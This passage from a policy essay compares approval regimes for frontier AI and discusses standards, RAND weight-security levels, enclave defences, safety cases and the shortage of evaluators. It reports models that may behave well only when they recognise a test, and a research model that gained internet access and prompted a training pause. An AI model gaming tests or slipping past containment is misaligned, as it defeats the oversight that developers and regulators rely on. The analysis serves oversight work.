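Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Regulation 155, the vehicle rule, instead requires the company to supply enough evidence to win approval. The evidence about a frontier model is often too thin to prove either that it is dangerous or that it is safe, so such a model would go on sale under the draft bill but stay off the market under an approach like Regulation 155's.

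### Standards that take years

ISO and IEC took about four years to produce ISO/IEC 27090, their guide to attacks on AI. By the time they finished, companies were already selling AI agents that could spend money. An authority that had to wait for a document like this before assessing a new kind of model would always lag behind the technology.

ETSI moved faster, turning the UK's code of practice into a European Standard in less than a year, partly because it started from a finished text. Legislators can avoid revising a regulation for each new threat by including a catch-all duty, like the one in Regulation 155 to assess "any other relevant risk". Lists of attacks and pass marks go out of date much sooner than such a duty, so a regulator would do better to keep them in a separate document that it can change within weeks.

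Developers can change their own rules even faster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. But a company that can tighten a threshold in a month can loosen it just as quickly. Outsiders may also disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

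For buildings and chips, the standard has to be written before anyone is sure what it should contain. Thiergart and colleagues started with the measures that take longest to put in place, because a developer can't add a shielded building or a new chip security feature at short notice. They want developers to be able to reach the highest level of security by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so a standard that took the usual four years would arrive after the data centres were built.

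### Attackers with a state behind them

Approving a model achieves little if somebody steals a copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of a model's safeguards are in its weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. Intelligence agencies may try to steal the most capable models.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attacker a system can probably stop:

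| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of the public's, several years and up to $1 billion |

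The support company would not meet level 3 while any engineer could copy the weights to a laptop. Larger developers have had the same weakness. In *Security*, a 2025 talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though he expected this to become less common.

The defences needed for each level change as attackers improve, as with the levels in IEC 62443. If AI tools let ten criminals do what once took a hundred government hackers, a developer would need most of the level 4 defences to stay at level 3. The EU code requires developers to plan for insiders and non-state outsiders, which is roughly level 3. It requires them to plan for attacks by states only if they expect such attacks.

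Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard for level 5, with advice from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere. It adds to NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, and borrows from the rules for rooms where US intelligence staff handle secrets. The main measures are:

- a network with no connection to the outside world
- separate *weight enclaves* within it, which hold the weights and run only software that the developer has tested and signed
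- a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave
- several grades of background check, and a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone.

The limit on outgoing data is the most interesting of these because it should work even after an attacker has broken in. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If an enclave could send out only 100 kilobytes a second (an invented figure), a thief would need about 116 days to copy one terabyte, which would give the developer time to notice. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because they are too large for anyone to memorise or pass on in conversation.

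The same defence does not protect the methods that make a model better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to these methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A spy could learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

The measures would also be costly. The limit on outgoing data might rule out training one model across several distant data centres, because the centres would have to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material hidden in training data.

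An assessor could check much of this, for example by measuring the enclave's connection and looking at the entry records. However, no test team can imitate 1,000 people working for years with secret techniques. A level 5 certificate would therefore show that the measures were in place, but whether they would stop a determined state would remain a matter of judgement. The draft describes only security that "could plausibly thwart" such an attack. It also lets each developer decide which models need this protection. A regulator would have to take over that decision, because otherwise a developer could avoid the cost by setting its threshold just above its latest model.

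Governments are starting to work on the problem. In 2026 NIST released SP 800-239, a draft on the security of AI data centres that analyses threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations, according to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme to reach that level, the highest. For level 5, at least, that seems more realistic than expecting companies to reach it in response to an audit.

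### No agreed measure of "secure enough"

An assessor can measure the connection to an enclave but has no comparable way to measure whether a model will behave safely in untested situations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Developers publish results from tests for this, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or only better at the tests.

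Developers have turned instead to the *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe, much as a cybersecurity case argues that a car is secure. OpenAI treats it as an "aspirational north star", and concedes that it is hard to argue as rigorously about AI as about an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each more capable model can behave in new and complicated ways.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the safeguards the company has put in place so far. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days that autumn, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and a model must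 pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

Some of these claims are easier to check than others. An inspector could order a halt without warning and time it. An authority could set a one-minute limit and fail any developer that exceeded it, much as China's vehicle standard uses fixed tests. A claim that the model's aims match its developer's intentions has no such test, so the case for it has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

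Anthropic's risk report shows how such an argument works. Its section on *misalignment*, behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, has eight main claims. One is that widespread, severe but undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". This rests on four supporting claims, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and direct tests of them. Each supporting claim is only that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

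Combining the four kinds of evidence into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. If two checks each have a 20% chance of missing a problem, both will miss it 4% of the time if they are independent, but 20% of the time if the same cause defeats both. One possible common cause, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could make several kinds of evidence misleading at once.

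Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to conclude that its monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested.

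A pass-or-fail certificate would have hidden most of this, because it could not show that the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning. Their reason for accepting it also might not hold for a more capable model. An approval based on this argument should therefore lapse with the next model, even if a vehicle-style certificate would still be valid for two more years.

The review also supports the use of written arguments. Because Anthropic had set out its claims one by one, outsiders could identify the weak ones. An earlier example is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support the company's claim of very low risk. Anthropic can currently choose whether to answer such criticisms, but a regulator could require the developer to answer them before approving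 the next model.

### Harm without an attacker

Most security standards assume an attacker. In their draft for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC define cybersecurity as making an AI system resilient against "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities", a phrase based on the act's introduction. Harm that a model causes without being attacked falls outside this definition, so a developer could meet every requirement in the draft without doing anything about that risk.

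This is a gap only if no other document fills it. The committee intends the draft to be used alongside other AI Act standards, and the act's rules on risk management and human oversight apply whether or not there is an attacker. Carmakers likewise have separate standards for AI safety and for security. But a buyer or official could still see the word "cybersecurity" on a certificate and wrongly assume that it covers everything the model might do.

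Many security measures also work regardless of who or what causes the problem. The support agent's refund cap stops an excessive refund whether an attacker asked for it or the model made a mistake. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, and expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against state attackers. But the first version of their standard has no measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

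Rules for frontier developers go further than the European draft. The EU code's security measures cover insider threats from the model itself. California requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. A vehicle-style regime for AI could adopt this broader definition from the start, but would have to deal with the lack of an agreed way to measure such risks.

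### Too few people to do the checking

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of frontier AI in December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary customer. Developers took part voluntarily, so evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Evaluators usually assessed a model once, although the developer kept changing it.

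Access has improved since. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, under protocols that cover secure on-site work, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. For the October review, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For the November work, METR saw extensive confidential data and had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether that affected the findings.

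METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the evidence themselves. A public authority could read the unredacted assessment, as the FDA reads a penetration tester's original report.

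Gyges argues that METR cannot act as a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant that close to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges is clearly right about authority, since METR cannot stop a release. His doubts about independence are harder to settle, because METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's reports. METR's small staff now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a national regime would need many more people with their skills.

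Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several specialist groups share an audit, and certifying auditors at different grades. Governments also have some expertise, since institutes in the UK and the US already test models before release. An authority could choose the evaluator and pay it from a common fund, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. There are few leading developers, and the fee would be a tiny part of their spending, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle, but training enough assessors will take longer.

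The dispute over US legislation includes whether evaluators should need a licence. Anthropic's draft bill would not require one, The Next Web reported. Licensing would let the government remove an evaluator that was careless or too close to its client. But it could also shrink a field that is already too small, and officials would struggle to judge applicants' competence because of the problem Cotra describes, that nobody has agreed on the methods. A licence could begin with conditions that officials can check now, such as who pays the evaluator, where its staff used to work and whether the developer can veto its report. Examinations in how to assess a frontier model could wait until there is an agreed method.
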